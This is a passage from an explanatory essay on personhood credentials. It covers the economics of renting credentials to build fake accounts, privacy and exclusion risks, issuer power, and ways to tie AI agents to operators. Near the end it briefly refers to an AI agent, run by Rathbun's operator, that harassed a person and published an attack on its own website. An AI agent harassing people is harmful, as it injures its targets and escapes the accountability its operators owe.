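An attacker who wants more accounts than the limit allows can pay other people to verify them. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever services do not limit how often someone can use a credential. Bots already send puzzles to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. One estimate put the underground market in account registration at $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year.

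Suppose a forum accepts credentials from J issuers and allows one account for each credential. An attacker who has enrolled with all of them gets J accounts for nothing. To control A accounts, the attacker has to rent the rest at a price of q each:

cost = q(A − J)

Each lender can also supply J credentials. The table shows what 50 accounts would cost at two invented prices.

| Issuers accepted | Attacker's own accounts | Accounts to rent | Lenders needed | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $20 each |
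|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49 | 49 | $98 | $980 |
| 3 | 3 | 47 | 16 | $94 | $940 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 4 | $80 | $800 |

Fifty phone-verified accounts on X would cost about $5, so having to rent credentials, even cheap ones, makes this attack many times more expensive. If the forum accepts more issuers, the attacker's total cost barely changes at a given rental price, but the attacker has to recruit far fewer people. The rental price probably falls too, since someone with ten credentials can rent out nine and still use the forum.

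A forum can accept many issuers without this problem if nobody qualifies for a credential from more than one. Adler and colleagues give the example of two states that each issue credentials only to their own residents. A forum that accepted ten such issuers would in effect be in the first row of the table. Issuers that rely on the same type of identity card could also check with one another whether somebody has already used a particular card.

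The rental price depends on what lenders could lose. They lose nothing if they are banned from a forum they never visit, so they might accept very little. They could also rent the same credential to a different attacker on every other service. But the supply on any one service is limited, because a lender can't be used again on a forum that has banned them, whereas a worker can solve thousands of puzzles a day. An attacker who lost 100 credentials a week on a forum that accepts only one issuer would need 5,200 new lenders a year.

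The way World recruits users may make this problem worse, because people who had their eyes scanned mainly for the cryptocurrency might also be willing to lend out their credentials. An issuer can make lending less convenient by asking for a fresh selfie from time to time, since the lender has to be available for each request. Several of Ide and Sharma's interviewees recommended regular biometric checks and credentials that expire. But a lender could charge for each selfie, and every honest holder would have to take them unpaid.

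### Anonymity, exclusion and power

People who are hiding from someone have good reason to fear any system that starts with a passport or an eye scan. If the system works as designed, the issuer knows that the woman in the example has a credential but not that she joined a support forum, and the forum does not know her name. This is much safer for her than sending the forum a photograph of her passport or paying with a card. But the credential hides nothing else about her. Her browser may still reveal who she is, and so may what she writes, as the experiments by Lermen and colleagues on anonymous posts suggest.

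The one-account limit also creates new risks for her. If her former partner can still unlock her phone, he can try to open an account on the forum with her credential, and if it is refused, he learns that she is already a member. On a forum she has not joined, he could open an account with her credential and behave badly enough to get her banned. Protecting the credential with a separate code would help, unless he could force her to reveal it.

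A government could refuse dissidents a credential. They could then turn to a foreign or private issuer, if their government lets it operate and the platform accepts it. Adler and colleagues also warn that readers may come to distrust anyone who has not verified their account, which would pressure people to enrol even where verification is officially optional.

The objection that credentials exclude people is harder to answer. A registration requirement drove honest editors away from the wikis Hill and Shaw studied, and an appointment with an Orb is a much bigger obstacle. Supporters of credentials reply that 3.3 billion people already lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and that a well-designed credential could be easier to get. That may be true eventually, but it does not help someone whose forum starts requiring a credential next month. Sites could do less harm by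 leaving reading and ordinary posting open to everyone, and requiring a credential only for the actions attackers most need to repeat, such as voting or writing to strangers. People could also set their inboxes to quarantine messages from unverified strangers.

Issuers would have considerable power even if they never learned what anyone did online, because they would decide who could enrol and could secretly create extra credentials for their own use. Their interests can also be complicated, as they are at World. Torpey points out that Altman is involved both in a company whose software makes fake video easier to produce and in one that sells proof of being human. Pantera Capital and Bain Capital, two of the first firms to try World ID for Zoom, have both invested in World's cryptocurrency, Bain through its crypto arm. Independent audits and published code would make misconduct easier to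 find. Having several issuers would give people a choice, but it would also let each attacker get more accounts unless the issuers serve different groups of people.

Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people about how such credentials should work. Participants were wary, partly because they did not know what risks a new technology might bring. Their willingness to use a credential varied with the data it required and the service it was for, such as banking or health care. They also cared whether the issuer was a government or a company, and whether they could enrol remotely. Some wanted the government to supervise issuers. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the interviews suggest that no single kind of issuer would satisfy everyone. Government supervision might also alarm people who fear the police, even if it reassured those who fear a former partner.

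### Identifying agents and their operators

A website could ask agents to identify themselves as agents and name their operators, instead of asking people to prove that they are human. An agent could sign each request with a cryptographic key, and a public register could link that key to a named operator. Adler and colleagues compare this to the certificates that let a browser check that it has reached the right website.

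A personhood credential can also be linked to an AI agent without naming the operator. World announced a tool for this, AgentKit, in March 2026. The identity company Okta and the web-hosting company Vercel are working with World on ways to confirm that a real person approved certain actions by an AI system, according to Axios. World's October products for banks also include agent verification, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

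| What a website can establish | Account with a personhood credential | Agent linked to a credential | Agent registered to a named operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real person took responsibility | Yes, unless they rented it out | Yes, unless they rented it out | Only if the register checks |
| Software is doing the writing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two accounts or agents have the same operator | Yes, if they used the same credential | Yes, if they used the same credential | Yes, unless the operator registered twice |
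| Whom a victim could sue | No | No | Yes, if the register is accurate |

Linking an agent to a credential would help hold operators like Rathbun's responsible without ending anonymity. If an agent harasses somebody, the platform can refuse all of that operator's agents from then on. But the operator loses only access to the platform, and the victim still has nobody to sue for damages. A third party could keep the operator's name sealed until a court asked for it. That would make it practical to hold operators liable, but it would also create a list of names that governments could demand and criminals could steal.

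Registration works only for agents whose operators cooperate, because a website cannot distinguish an unsigned agent from a person unless it asks people for credentials. Adler and colleagues argue that voluntary labels could still become informative, because honest operators would want to verify their agents and people would grow suspicious of the rest. This should work in a marketplace, where a buyer can refuse to deal with an unverified agent. It works less well for harassment, because a threat can harm a victim who does not trust the sender.

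None of these schemes prevents an agent from publishing on its own website, where no platform decides who may have an account. The company hosting the site could demand a credential or a name, but the operator could move to another host or run the site from home. Search engines and chatbots could give less weight to pages that no verified person has signed. That might have eased Shambaugh's worry about an employer's chatbot finding the attack, but Rathbun's operator could have signed the page. It would also give less weight to most of the honest pages already on the web, which have no such signature.
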